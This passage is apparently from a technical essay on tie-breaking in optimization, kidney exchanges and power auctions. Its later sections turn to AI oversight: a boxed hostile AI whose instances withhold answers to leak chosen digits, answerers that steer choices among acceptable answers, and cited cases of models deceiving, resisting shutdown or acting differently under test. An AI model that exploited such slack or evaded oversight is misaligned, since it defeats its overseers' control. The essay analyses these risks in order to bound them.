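| 9.99 | 20 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 10.00 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10.01 | 80 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10.50 | 80 | 75 | 59.8 |
| 11.00 | 80 | 80 | 69.8 |

At a price of 10.50, the penalty adds 2.50 to the lowest possible bill of 1,010, and the tolerance method adds 10.10. In return, a small error in a price changes the plan only slightly. The tolerance method requires the solver to find the lowest cost first and then solve a convex quadratic program.

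Mixed-integer programs don't become smooth in this way, because there may be no acceptable plan between two very different ones. Suppose a cargo must go entirely by ship for 1,010 or entirely by rail for 1,000. If the tolerance is 1% and the order puts the ship first, the rule selects the ship. If the ship's price then rises by one cent, the rule selects rail. Without the tolerance, the answer would switch when the ship's price passed 1,000, so the tolerance only moves the switch to 1,010.

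## Tie-breaking in organ exchanges and markets

How a tie is broken can decide who gets a transplant in a kidney exchange or who gets paid in a power auction. Most European kidney exchanges break ties with an ordered list of criteria, though researchers have proposed lotteries instead. Europe's power auction uses fixed rules that must give the same result every time.

### How a kidney exchange chooses transplants

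A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose blood or tissue type is incompatible. A kidney exchange looks for ways for such patient–donor pairs to trade donors. In a *cycle*, each donor gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. A *chain* starts when a donor with no paired patient gives to a patient in one of the pairs. That patient's donor gives to the next pair's patient, and so on, until the last donor, who usually gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list. Programs keep cycles short because surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

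The standard integer program has a variable x_c for every possible cycle or chain c, which is 1 if the exchange goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. If exchange c contains n_c transplants, the program maximizes

Σ n_c x_c, subject to Σ x_c ≤ 1 for each pair or unpaired donor,

where the second sum covers the exchanges that include that pair or donor. If the program allows only swaps between two pairs, a computer can find the maximum in polynomial time. Allowing cycles of three makes the problem NP-hard, as Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, explain.

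Maximizing the number of transplants often doesn't determine which patients receive them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give an example with three patient-donor pairs. One pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and the other two have the reverse. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so two patients get a kidney and one doesn't. The solver's internal details determine which of the other two patients goes without.

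Larger pools have far more ties. Delorme, García and colleagues (2023) found in *New Algorithms for Hierarchical Optimization in Kidney Exchange Programs* that a pool of 50 patients and three unpaired donors could have more than 1,000 plans with the maximum number of transplants. With 100 patients and five unpaired donors, there could be more than 100,000.

### Ordered criteria in Britain and Spain

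The UK program, run by NHS Blood and Transplant, applies five criteria in strict order, which Delorme and colleagues list as follows:

1. Maximize the number of *effective two-way exchanges*. These are swaps between two pairs, and three-way cycles in which two of the pairs could still swap if the third dropped out.
2. Maximize the number of transplants.
3. Minimize the number of three-way exchanges.
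4. Maximize the number of *cross arcs*. A cross arc is a possible donation between two participants in an exchange that the exchange doesn't use, but that may save part of it if someone falls ill.
5. Maximize the total score of the transplants, using a score for each possible donation.

Spain first maximizes the number of transplants, then the number of separate exchanges, then the number of cross arcs, then the number of patients who are hard to match because of their antibodies, and finally the total score. Barkel and colleagues list only four of these criteria, leaving out the one for hard-to-match patients.

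The order of the criteria can change who gets a kidney even when the number of transplants isn't tied. Suppose pair 2 can either swap with pair 1 or join a three-way cycle with pairs 3 and 4, and no two pairs in that cycle could swap on their own. Spain would choose the cycle because it gives three transplants rather than two. The UK would choose the swap because it counts as one effective two-way exchange and the cycle counts as none. The patient in pair 1 would therefore get a kidney only in the UK, and the patients in pairs 3 and 4 only in Spain. The UK's order leads to one fewer planned transplant here, but it avoids a three-way cycle, which is more likely than a swap to collapse before surgery.

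These lists narrow the choice a lot, but they don't guarantee a single plan. Two patients with the same compatible donors and the same scores can still be interchangeable after the fifth criterion. Plans can also tie when they give kidneys to the same patients. In an example from Gentry and colleagues, four pairs in Boston and Atlanta can all get transplants either through two local swaps or through two swaps between the cities. A criterion based only on the patients can't separate these plans, although the second requires people to travel.

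### Who sets the priorities

National programs choose their own criteria, and in the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant must approve any new list of criteria. The main organ-sharing network in the United States uses a single weighted score instead of an ordered list. Freedman and colleagues report that committees often set such weights ad hoc and with little transparency.

Freedman and colleagues tested whether the public could supply the priorities. They first asked 100 people online which characteristics a kidney policy should consider. Age, health-related behavior and general health ranked highest. Another 289 people then compared fictional patients who differed in age, past drinking and whether they had had skin cancer. When a comparison included the young, healthy patient who rarely drank, people chose that patient 94% of the time. The researchers turned these choices into weights and used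 them only to break ties between plans with the maximum number of transplants.

In simulations, the exact weights hardly mattered as long as they ranked the patients in the same order. But the ranking greatly affected patients whose combination of blood types made them hard to match, since a maximum plan can most easily leave these patients out. Freedman and colleagues present the survey as a proof of concept and say a real program would have to involve doctors, policymakers and patients.

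Participants can affect the outcome through the data they supply. Patients may refuse older donors, and donors may refuse to travel. A patient who accepts more donors makes more exchanges possible and may add cross arcs to the plans that include that patient. Hospitals decide which of their pairs to enter, so economists have also looked for rules that give hospitals a reason to report every patient.

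### Making the ordering affordable

Delorme and colleagues measured how much time the extra criteria take on random pools modeled on UK data. They used a list of criteria that they think would suit the UK if it allowed longer chains: the number of transplants first, then avoiding long chains and three-way exchanges, and finally cross arcs and scores.

For 400 patients, the standard integer program took 60 seconds on average to maximize the number of transplants and 867 seconds to apply all five criteria. Breaking ties therefore took more than 13 times as long as finding the maximum. Delorme and colleagues reduced the total to 1.2 seconds with four techniques.

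The program can remove exchanges that can't be in a best plan. Suppose the relaxation, which allows fractions of an exchange, gives a maximum of 47.6 transplants. No real plan can then have more than 47. The solution also shows how far the 47.6 would fall if the plan had to include a particular chain. If it would fall to 46.8 or less, no plan with that chain can have 47 transplants, so the program can drop the chain. If the remaining exchanges don't allow 47 transplants, the program lowers its target to 46 and restores the chains it dropped too early. In the tests, the first target was right 99% of the time, and the program could drop 99.2% of the exchanges after the first criterion.

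In diving, the program assumes the rounded bounds for the first two criteria are achievable and skips the whole-number problems that would confirm this. It solves its first whole-number problem at the third criterion. If no plan meets the assumed values, it goes back and corrects them.

**Removing dominated chains.** Suppose an unpaired donor gives to patient X, X's donor to Y, Y's donor to Z, and Z's donor to the waiting list. If Z's donor could give to Y instead, Y and Z could swap donors and the chain could stop after X. The same patients would get kidneys without the long chain, so the replacement always does better on the second criterion. For 400 patients, discarding chains that could be replaced this way removed about 970,000 of the 1.47 million longest chains.

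**Switching models.** The standard model needs a variable for every chain. Another model has a variable for each possible donation at each position in a chain, and the solver links these donations into chains. This second model is much smaller, but it can't easily count cross arcs, which depend on the whole chain. The program uses the smaller model for the first three criteria and the standard model for the last two, when few chains are left.

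The table shows the average times for 400 patients as Delorme and colleagues added the techniques one by one.

| Method | First criterion | All five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program | 60 s | 867 s |
| Remove exchanges that can't be in a best plan | 31 s | 35 s |
| Add diving | 28 s | 33 s |
| Add removal of dominated chains | 7.8 s | 9.9 s |
| Add model switching | 0.45 s | 1.2 s |

Once the program has removed most exchanges, the later criteria take little time to apply because only about a thousand exchanges are left. Spain's criteria are harder to apply because the country allows longer chains. For 200 patients, the improved program cut the time for the first four criteria from 3.7 hours to 0.6 seconds. But with 1,400 patients and 280 unpaired donors, it finished only one of 30 test pools within an hour.

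Delorme and colleagues prove that their program reaches the best possible value on every criterion, but two programs that correctly follow the national list of criteria could still give kidneys to different patients.

### Drawing lots

A lottery gives every tied patient a known chance instead of leaving the choice to the solver. Demeulemeester and colleagues compare four ways of setting the chances:

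- Give every optimal plan the same probability.
- Make the lowest chance of any participant as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This is the *leximin* rule.
- Maximize the product of everyone's chances, which is called the *Nash* rule.
- Put the participants in random order. The first keeps only the optimal plans that include them, the next does the same with the remaining plans if possible, and so on until one plan is left.

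The school with three places for five applicants, including the inseparable twins, shows how much the rules differ. Demeulemeester and colleagues treat the twins as one participant, but a school could also enter them as two. The table gives the chance of a place under each rule.

| Rule | Twins entered as one | Twins entered as two |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each plan | Twins 75%, others 50% | Twins 75%, others 50% |
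| Leximin | Everyone 60% | Everyone 60% |
| Nash | Twins 37.5%, others 75% | Everyone 60% |
| Random order | Twins 50%, others 67% | Twins 70%, others 53% |

Under the random-order rule, the twins' parents would want to register them separately, because the twins would then have two chances to come early in the order, and either one brings in both children. The registration rules can therefore matter as much as the draw. Separate registration gives no such advantage under leximin.

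The equal-probability rule favors people who happen to appear in many optimal plans, although it may sound like the most neutral rule. It can give someone a very small chance of being selected merely because few of those plans include them.

An algorithm can find the leximin lottery without listing every optimal plan. It starts with a few plans and uses a linear program to find the best probabilities for them. It then searches for another optimal plan that would raise the lowest chance, adds it to the list and recalculates. When no such plan exists, the lowest chance is as high as it can be, and the algorithm moves on to the participants whose chances can still be raised. A similar algorithm finds the Nash lottery, using a nonlinear objective.

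For kidney exchanges with 70 pairs, finding one optimal plan took 0.03 seconds on average. Drawing a plan by random order took 0.05 seconds, the leximin lottery 1.7 seconds and the Nash lottery 14 seconds. Each pool had about 30 patients whose outcome depended on the choice of plan, and identifying them added about a second.

Random order also protected the worst-off patients fairly well. In every kidney test, the lowest chance any patient had was at least 40% of the highest minimum that any lottery could achieve. When all plans were equally likely, the lowest chance was below 5% of that value in 30 of the 50 largest pools.

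A lottery over optimal plans can favor some patients if a shortcut leaves out some of the plans. Demeulemeester and colleagues describe three patients and three optimal plans, each of which treats a different two of them. An earlier method collects plans only until every patient appears in one, so it stops after two plans. If the program then tosses a coin between those two, the patient who is in both is certain of a transplant and the others each have a 50% chance. Choosing among all three plans with equal probability would give each patient a two-thirds chance.

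The shortcuts of Delorme and colleagues don't cause this problem, because they remove only exchanges that can't be part of any plan with the best values on the ordered criteria. A program could therefore apply its national list first, then hold a lottery among the plans that still tie.

### Patients whom no maximum plan includes

A lottery among tied plans doesn't help a patient who isn't in any of them. In the example with four pairs, the only plan with three transplants is the three-way cycle, which leaves out pair 1, so pair 1 has no chance of a transplant as long as maximizing the number of transplants takes priority.

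In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) work out what happens if the lottery may also include the swap. Under the leximin rule, the swap and the cycle each have a probability of one half, which lowers the average number of transplants from 3 to 2.5 and raises pair 1's chance from zero to 50%. Under the Nash rule, the swap has a probability of one third, and the average is 2.67 transplants.

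Chang and colleagues prove that if a pair could take part in some two-way or three-way exchange, there is a plan that includes it and has at most three fewer transplants than the maximum, however large the pool is. In the worst case, the pair needs two partners who are already in separate three-way cycles. Removing them breaks both cycles and loses six transplants, and the new cycle restores three. In about half of their test pools, giving up at most one transplant was enough to give every such pair a chance of being included.

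Chang and colleagues also tested lotteries that keep the maximum number of transplants, using 25 pools drawn from the records of a US exchange. Each pool had 200 pairs and ten unpaired donors, and the program allowed three-way cycles and chains of any length. Computing a leximin lottery took about ten seconds on a laptop. The lottery gave pairs that the ordinary solver almost always excluded about a one in five chance of being included. In a separate test without chains, requiring the fewest possible three-way cycles hardly changed the leximin chances, so a program may be able to keep some ordered criteria without making the lottery much less fair.

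A much simpler method did almost as well in these tests. The researchers shuffled the variables and constraints before each run and took whatever plan the solver returned. In a simulation with new patients arriving every month, shuffling shortened waiting times about as much as the leximin lottery did.

Demeulemeester and colleagues found shuffling much less effective. In almost all of their largest kidney pools, it left at least one patient with less than 5% of the best achievable minimum chance. The two studies used different pools, programs and measures. Chang and colleagues compared the whole range of chances, averaged over many pools, while a minimum depends only on the worst-off patient. Shuffling can spread transplants more widely and still leave someone with almost no chance. With shuffling, patients also don't learn their chances, whereas a leximin lottery calculates them in advance.

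Whichever lottery a program uses, it should run the draw itself or let outsiders verify it, so that nobody can keep redrawing until a favored patient wins.

### Europe's day-ahead power auction

Electricity markets also have to break ties, but Europe's regulators require the same orders to produce the same result, which rules out a new random draw each time. Buyers and sellers across most of Europe submit orders for the next day, and an algorithm called EUPHEMIA decides which to accept and at what prices. It maximizes the *economic surplus*, the combined gain of buyers and sellers plus the revenue from congested power lines.

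Maximizing surplus can leave both prices and volumes undetermined. Suppose one seller wants at least €40 per megawatt-hour for 100 megawatt-hours, and one buyer will pay up to €60. If they trade the full amount, the surplus is €2,000 at any price from €40 to €60. The buyer gets all of it at €40, and the seller gets all of it at €60. If both had named €50, the surplus would be zero however much they traded, so maximizing it wouldn't determine the volume.

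The *Common set of requirements for the price coupling algorithm* (2024), issued by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, requires a unique result in every case. If solutions have equal surplus, deterministic rules must settle the prices and each zone's imports or exports. Deterministic rules must also settle ties between individual orders and the choices the solver makes when it splits the problem into cases, and the software must log these choices. The rules and data on how often the algorithm uses them must be open to audit.

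The exchanges set out how the algorithm settles volumes in PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024). It works through these steps in order:

1. Minimize *curtailment*, which means rejecting orders from people who were willing to trade at any allowed price.
2. Share the remaining curtailment between zones.
3. Maximize the accepted volume. This favors a trade at €50 over no trade in the example above.
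4. Enforce the ranking of *merit orders*, a special type of order.
5. Settle any remaining choice between power flows.

This is a lexicographic rule, and some of its steps involve a political choice. Under ACER's requirements, each zone can either keep its shortages local or share them. If zones share, the algorithm makes the percentage of rejected orders as equal as possible. In parts of the network where flows through many lines depend on each other, this may reduce the economic surplus, in which case the rule overrides the objective rather than just breaking ties.

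ACER has also set priorities for a planned extension that would buy reserve capacity in the same auction. If cross-border capacity is equally valuable for ordinary electricity and for reserves, ordinary electricity gets it. Among reserves, automatic ones come before manual ones, but grid operators may ask for a different order at their own borders.

A deterministic rule makes the result reproducible but can still systematically favor someone. For example, if the rule always preferred the order with the lower identification number, an auditor could reproduce every decision, yet the same trader might win every tie. ACER requires equal treatment of orders from all exchanges and grid operators. A record of how often each rule applies would help an auditor notice other patterns of favoritism.

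The rules for exact ties also don't cover every close decision. The algorithm has to finish within a time limit, and PCR PXs describe a search that quickly finds a good solution and then tries to improve it. If the algorithm stops early, its search method determines which of several near-equal solutions it has reached. In the New England simulations, choices between near-equal solutions shifted millions of dollars between power stations.

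Traders can often avoid a tie by changing their orders. If two sellers both ask €50 and the market needs only one of them, either can ask €49.99. When a third seller's higher offer sets the price for everyone, the lower offer doesn't reduce what the seller earns. A rule that shares a shortage in proportion to orders encourages buyers to order more than they need. A buyer who needs 100 megawatt-hours and expects a 20% cut can order 125. If many buyers do this, a larger share of each order goes unfilled, and buyers who order only what they need get less. But a buyer who overestimates the cut has to pay for electricity it doesn't need.

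## An answerer with aims of its own

Patients, traders and plant owners influence an answer through the data they submit. An answerer with aims of its own can do so more directly, by looking through the answers the checker would accept and returning whichever suits it best.

### A hostile answerer in a box

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than any person and wants to destroy human civilization. The AI sits in a box, and everything it sends out goes through an automatic filter. The owner wants something from it that a program can check, such as a mathematical proof.

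If the filter lets out any valid proof, the AI can choose which one. Christiano worries that a correct proof could also encode a threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence, or that a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. A stricter correctness check would not help, because such answers are correct.

Christiano proposed letting out only a yes or a no. The AI gives its proof to the filter, which reports after exactly ten minutes whether it received a valid one, so the AI can't send signals through its timing either. The owner releases the AI into another world, where it can't affect humans, if the report is yes, and destroys the AI if the report is no. The owner then creates a new instance of the AI for the next question. The proposal assumes that the AI cares more about its own release than about harming humanity.

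The owner can extract a whole proof using only yes-or-no reports. The owner asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until an instance succeeds. Next, the owner asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0, or with 1 if that fails, and continues digit by digit. This procedure applies a lexicographic rule through an untrusted solver. If every instance cooperates, the result is the shortest proof the AI can find, and the first in dictionary order among those of equal length.

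The method takes about two questions per binary digit. Christiano also sketches a version that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. It finds the length by repeated halving, then narrows down the proofs with random conditions, as in Chen and Toda's method. When only one proof is left, the AI can send the whole proof at once, because no other message would pass. This version extracts a random proof rather than the first one.

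### Why the scheme failed

An instance can't fake a yes, because the filter requires a valid proof, but it can always cause a no by sending nothing. Apophenia, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that this lets the AI send out digits of its choice.

Suppose the AI plans the hundred shipments when both carriers charge 10. The owner wants the optimal plan that comes first alphabetically, which sends everything by A. The owner asks the first instance for an optimal plan that sends shipment 1 by A. If the instance withholds its plan, the owner concludes that none exists and sends the shipment by B. If this happens for all hundred shipments, the owner sends everything by B.

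An instance that falsely answers no ceases to exist, which Christiano expected to be enough of a deterrent. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the instances could coordinate without communicating, because each could predict that the others were in the same situation. They would need a target that all of them would think of, and the commenter jsteinhardt suggested the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message. Another commenter, nshepperd, explained that the instances might gain from this because the message could lead people to release an AI that pursues a compromise among all the instances' goals.

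Christiano answered that the others could do nothing to compensate an instance for being destroyed. A suitable AI might care only about whether its reward button is pressed before its punishment button, in which case no later favor would matter to it. Wei Dai, another participant, later suggested that the instances might commit to cooperating before any of them had looked for a proof. None would yet know whether it would gain or lose from the agreement, so all might find it worthwhile. Christiano replied that he had learned much since writing the post, and he added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

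The objection defeats the incentives but not the reasoning about choice. The commenter jimrandomh described the aim as preventing the AI from giving an answer that is correct but otherwise optimized against the owner. If the checker accepts only one answer, the AI has nothing left to optimize, whatever its aims and however well its instances cooperate. For the shipments, the company can set up such a check without trusting anyone, because the all-A plan is permitted and no plan comes before it alphabetically.

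For harder problems, the owner would need proof that no earlier answer exists. Christiano thought there was probably no reasonably short proof that a given proof of a hard theorem is the shortest, so he asked only for the shortest proof of the theorem that the AI could find. The owner then has to trust the AI whenever it says it can't find a shorter one.

An answer can be harmful even if nobody chose it. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. Picking a cure at random or in dictionary order would then give no protection.

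### The worst accepted answer

An owner who can't narrow the accepted set to one answer can still ask how much harm the worst accepted answer would do. *Bilevel optimization* studies this kind of question. In it, a *leader* makes a decision x, and a *follower* then solves a problem that depends on x. Here the leader is the company that writes the problem and sets the rules, and the follower is the answerer.

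Let f(x, y) be the cost that the follower minimizes, φ(x) its lowest possible value, and F(x, y) the leader's own loss. In this notation, the accepted set is

Z(x; δ) = all permitted y with f(x, y) ≤ φ(x) + δ,

where δ is the tolerance in units of cost. If several answers tie, the leader's problem isn't well defined until somebody specifies which one the follower returns. The *optimistic* version assumes the tied answer that is best for the leader:

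minimize over x the smallest F(x, y) with y in Z(x; 0).

As *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) points out, this in effect lets the leader choose the follower's answer from among the optimal ones. The *pessimistic* version assumes the worst tied answer:

minimize over x the largest F(x, y) with y in Z(x; 0).

*Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) extends the pessimistic idea to answers that are only close to optimal. In its *near-optimal robust* version, the leader's constraints G(x, y) ≤ 0 must hold for every y in Z(x; δ). The basic form protects only these constraints and still evaluates the leader's loss at the most favorable optimal answer, while a stricter form protects the loss as well.

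In one of their examples, each side chooses a single number. We can read it as a company that spends x on a contractor's equipment. The contractor can then produce up to 1 + x/10 tons and tries to produce as much as possible, while the company needs at least 1 − x/10 tons. If the contractor always reaches its maximum, the company can spend nothing and get exactly the 1 ton it needs. If the contractor may fall short of its maximum by up to 0.1 tons, the company has to spend 0.5. The maximum is then 1.05 tons, so the contractor produces at least the 0.95 tons the company needs.

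Now suppose each shipment by B does harm of 5 that the bill doesn't include, such as noise in a village along the way. With A at 10, B at 11 and a 1% tolerance, the worst accepted plan sends ten shipments by B. This adds only 10 to the bill but does harm of 50. The table shows how different rules change this.

| B's price | Tolerance | Additional rule | Most shipments by B | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
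| 11 | 1% | None | 10 | 50 |
| 11 | 0.1% | None | 1 | 5 |
| 11 | 0.05% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1% | Harm of at most 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 11 | 1% | Score B as if it charged 12.01 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | Any | None | 100 | 500 |
| 10 | Any | Harm of at most 20 | 4 | 20 |

A cap on harm works even when plans tie, but the company has to know about the harm and be able to measure it. A smaller tolerance requires neither, but it doesn't help with ties. The surcharge in the fifth row solves a near-optimal robust problem. If the company wants every accepted plan to cause harm of at most 20 and can set prices only in whole cents, the lowest score it can give B is 12.01. At 12.00, a plan with five shipments by B would add exactly 10 to the score and still pass.

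In this example, an answerer with harmful aims does little more harm than a random choice would. A random accepted plan does harm of about 49 on average, because nearly all of them use the whole tolerance. But suppose only ten particular shipments do harm if they go by B, perhaps because they contain chemicals and B's route passes a reservoir. A random accepted plan then does harm of about 5 on average, while the worst one still does 50. An answerer's aims matter most when the harm requires a specific combination of choices.

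### Calculating the worst case

If the follower's problem is a linear program and the harm is also linear, the range calculation finds the worst accepted answer in polynomial time. *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2020) shows that requiring whole-number answers can make this much harder, even if finding the optimum is easy. Many matching or routing problems are easy because their relaxations automatically have whole-number solutions, but adding a limit on the objective value can destroy this property.

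Three shipments are enough to show why. Each is cheapest by A, so the cheapest plan is easy to find. Moving the first to B adds 6 to the cost and causes harm of 66, while moving either of the others adds 5 and causes harm of 50. With a slack of 10, the worst accepted plan moves the second and third shipments, for a total harm of 100. Moving the shipment with the most harm per unit of cost first gives only 66, because neither of the others then fits within the slack. If shipments could be split, the worst plan would move the whole first shipment and four fifths of another, for a harm of 106. With many shipments, finding the worst accepted plan is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard.

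Curved harm functions can cause the same difficulty even when no variable has to be a whole number. If harm grows ever faster with the amount shipped, finding the maximum harm over the accepted set is NP-hard in general, even when the follower's problem is linear.

The leader must also choose x, which is already NP-hard in the optimistic version when everything is linear. Besançon and colleagues prove that protection against near-optimal answers usually leaves the problem in the same complexity class. With linear problems and linear harm, it stays in NP. If the follower solves a mixed-integer program, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ with or without this protection. In that class, a program could quickly check a proposed decision if it got instant answers to NP questions, and the worst-case calculation adds more questions of the same kind to the check. This is still extra work in practice, and *A Review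 of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the pessimistic version as effectively a three-level task.

### Making the preferred answer win clearly

Game theorists have studied how much a leader loses by preparing for such a follower. In a *Stackelberg game*, the leader commits to a strategy, which may be a random mixture of actions, and the follower sees it and responds. The standard analysis assumes that the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favor. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any response that costs it less than δ of its own utility, and assume the response that is worst for the leader. With u_L and u_F for the two players' utilities, the leader solves

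maximize over x the smallest u_L(x, j), over all j with u_F(x, j) > max u_F(x, ·) − δ.

The leader's loss depends on how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer any given action. Let Δ be the largest margin such that, for every follower action, some leader strategy makes that action better for the follower than all others by at least Δ. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the standard analysis.

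The proof combines two strategies. The leader's ordinary best strategy makes the preferred response at least as good for the follower as any other. A second strategy makes it better than any other by Δ. If the leader plays the second with probability δ/Δ, the preferred response is better by at least δ on average, so it is the only one the follower will accept. With δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, the leader plays the second strategy 10% of the time and gives up at most 0.1 in payoff. The surcharge on B similarly widens the gap between the plan the company wants and the alternatives.

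Finding the best robust strategy is harder than finding the ordinary one, which takes polynomial time. Gan and colleagues prove that even coming within 1/(2n) of the best value is NP-hard, where n is the number of follower actions. In one of their games, two simpler choices, the ordinary strategy and the strategy that prepares for every possible response, both leave the leader at least 0.25 below the best value.

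*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) extends the approach to games in continuous time with chance events and several followers. It uses the followers' approximate equilibria, partly because the set of exact equilibria is very sensitive to the leader's decision.

These guarantees require a limit on how much the follower will give up. An instance in Christiano's box that causes a false "no" exceeds that limit, because it gives up what its owner thought it valued most. A small δ allows for carelessness, imprecise calculation and mild preferences, but not for a serious mistake about what the answerer wants.

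### Designs that only have to beat a record

AI systems already supply solutions to open-ended design problems for which nobody knows the optimum. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, searches for better computer programs. In each round, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model changes some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, typically written by the user, scores the results. The best ones become the starting point for the next round. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data center scheduling and computer circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses.

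Researchers usually judge such systems by whether they beat earlier scores. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. A record shows that the new design is better than the old one, but gives no bound on how much better a design could be. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) argues that most AI systems can't justifiably be said to find a global optimum, because they explore only some of the possible candidates. Justifying that claim would require a proof that the optimum is among the candidates the system can reach, or that no candidate outside them is better.

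The rule "accept anything that beats the record" can leave more choice than an ordinary tolerance. Suppose the company's best known plan costs 1,020, B charges 11, and nobody has worked out a lower bound. A plan that costs 1,019 beats the record and can send nineteen shipments by B, causing harm of 95. An answerer that already has the all-A plan could submit this plan instead, then one that costs 1,018 the next month, and get credit for an improvement each time.

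In an evolutionary search, the language model proposes programs and an evaluator makes the final selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, explains that only correct, highly ranked programs go back into the pool. The ranking can also preserve variety in properties such as program length. A model aiming to get an unscored feature into the final design would have to put it into programs that also score well, and keep it there through later rounds. But if every high-scoring proposal had the feature, the evaluator would have to select a program with it.

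The evaluator may also leave out things the user wants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints that would guide it to valid solutions. Until they found a constraint, the search could violate it, even without any aims of its own.

### Telling an aim from a habit

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models deceived people, resisted shutdown or changed their behavior when they detected a test. Such experiments test for conduct that an observer can recognize as wrong from a single case. It is harder to detect a model that chooses among equally good answers to serve its own aims, because each answer is acceptable on its own.

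A pattern shows up only over many choices. Suppose an AI agent plans 100 separate shipments, each with two equally priced carriers, A and B, and picks B at least 65 times. A run of 100 fair coin tosses would produce 65 or more heads less than once in 500 attempts. That still wouldn't show a preference for B, because the agent may prefer whichever option is listed second. To check, the tester can swap the order and the names. Choices that follow the position would show a habit like that of the solvers that always rejected the twins, while choices that follow the carrier would show that something about B matters to the agent.

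The tester can then raise B's price until the agent stops choosing it. If the agent still picks B at 10.05 but not at 10.10, the most extra cost it will accept to get B is between 0.5% and 1%. The owner can use this range as a rough value for δ in the robust calculations, if the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

A model can favor one carrier without aiming to. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often train models on human ratings, which rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. If raters like answers that mention well-known companies, the model may learn to choose those companies when the stated criteria leave a tie.

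### A training target with only one solution

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed removing such choices through training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a *Scientist AI*, a system without goals of its own that estimates probabilities, such as the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm. The proposal requires each question to have only one valid probability, because a hidden agent could use a choice among equally correct answers to influence events.

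The training method penalizes the system for any difference from the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a fixed set of initial assumptions and the data. For an ordinary question, the penalty, or *loss*, is zero only if the system gives exactly that probability, so a system with zero loss has no choice of answer.

Even with perfect training, this argument has two exceptions. One occurs when a question asks for the probability of Y given an impossible X. That probability is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, which here is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. The proposal addresses this by making sure that questions contain no contradictions.

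Predictions that affect their own outcome are the other exception. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if the AI announces that failure is likely, because depositors will withdraw their money, and a 5% chance otherwise. Both "90%" and "5%" would then be correct once announced. The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In the 2026 version, ordinary software outside the AI's control breaks the tie between self-consistent predictions, using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the prediction with less expected harm.

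Real training stops before the loss reaches zero, and uniqueness then guarantees much less. Suppose the loss is the average squared error over a million equally weighted questions, and training reduces it to one millionth. The squared errors still add up to 1. The system could be perfect on 999,999 questions and completely wrong on the last one, or off by 0.1 on a hundred questions that matter for safety.

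Giving safety questions more weight helps. If 10,000 of them make up 10% of the loss, their squared errors can add up to at most 0.1. One answer could then be off by about 0.32, or ten by 0.1 each. The 2026 version requires a minimum weight for these questions.

The 2025 proposal allows for imperfect training by estimating the system's error and rejecting an action if the risk might be too high within that margin. This works if the estimate covers the questions where the system is wrong. Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about training in general. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that a model's limited capacity, finite data and imperfect optimization guarantee systematic deviations from the intended objective, however well developers specify it.

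Bengio and colleagues address this problem by asking how common dangerous systems are among imperfect ones. They call a system dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. They then group all possible systems into *loss bands*, each containing systems with nearly the same loss. A loss band is similar to an accepted set, since the loss can't distinguish its members. Let R be the largest share of dangerous systems in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then at every stage of training,

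probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, an AI that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one system in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of systems that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A real system's errors could easily be related, because the same network produces all its answers. If one system in a hundred underestimates this kind of harm throughout, R is at least 1%. Such a broad error would probably raise the loss, but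 R is the largest share in any band, including those with high loss.

C matters just as much, as the ten shipments with chemicals show. Exactly one of the 19 trillion accepted plans sends all ten by B, so R is one in 19 trillion. Choosing at random would almost never produce that plan, but an answerer that wants the harm picks it every time, which makes C equal to 19 trillion and the bound equal to 1.

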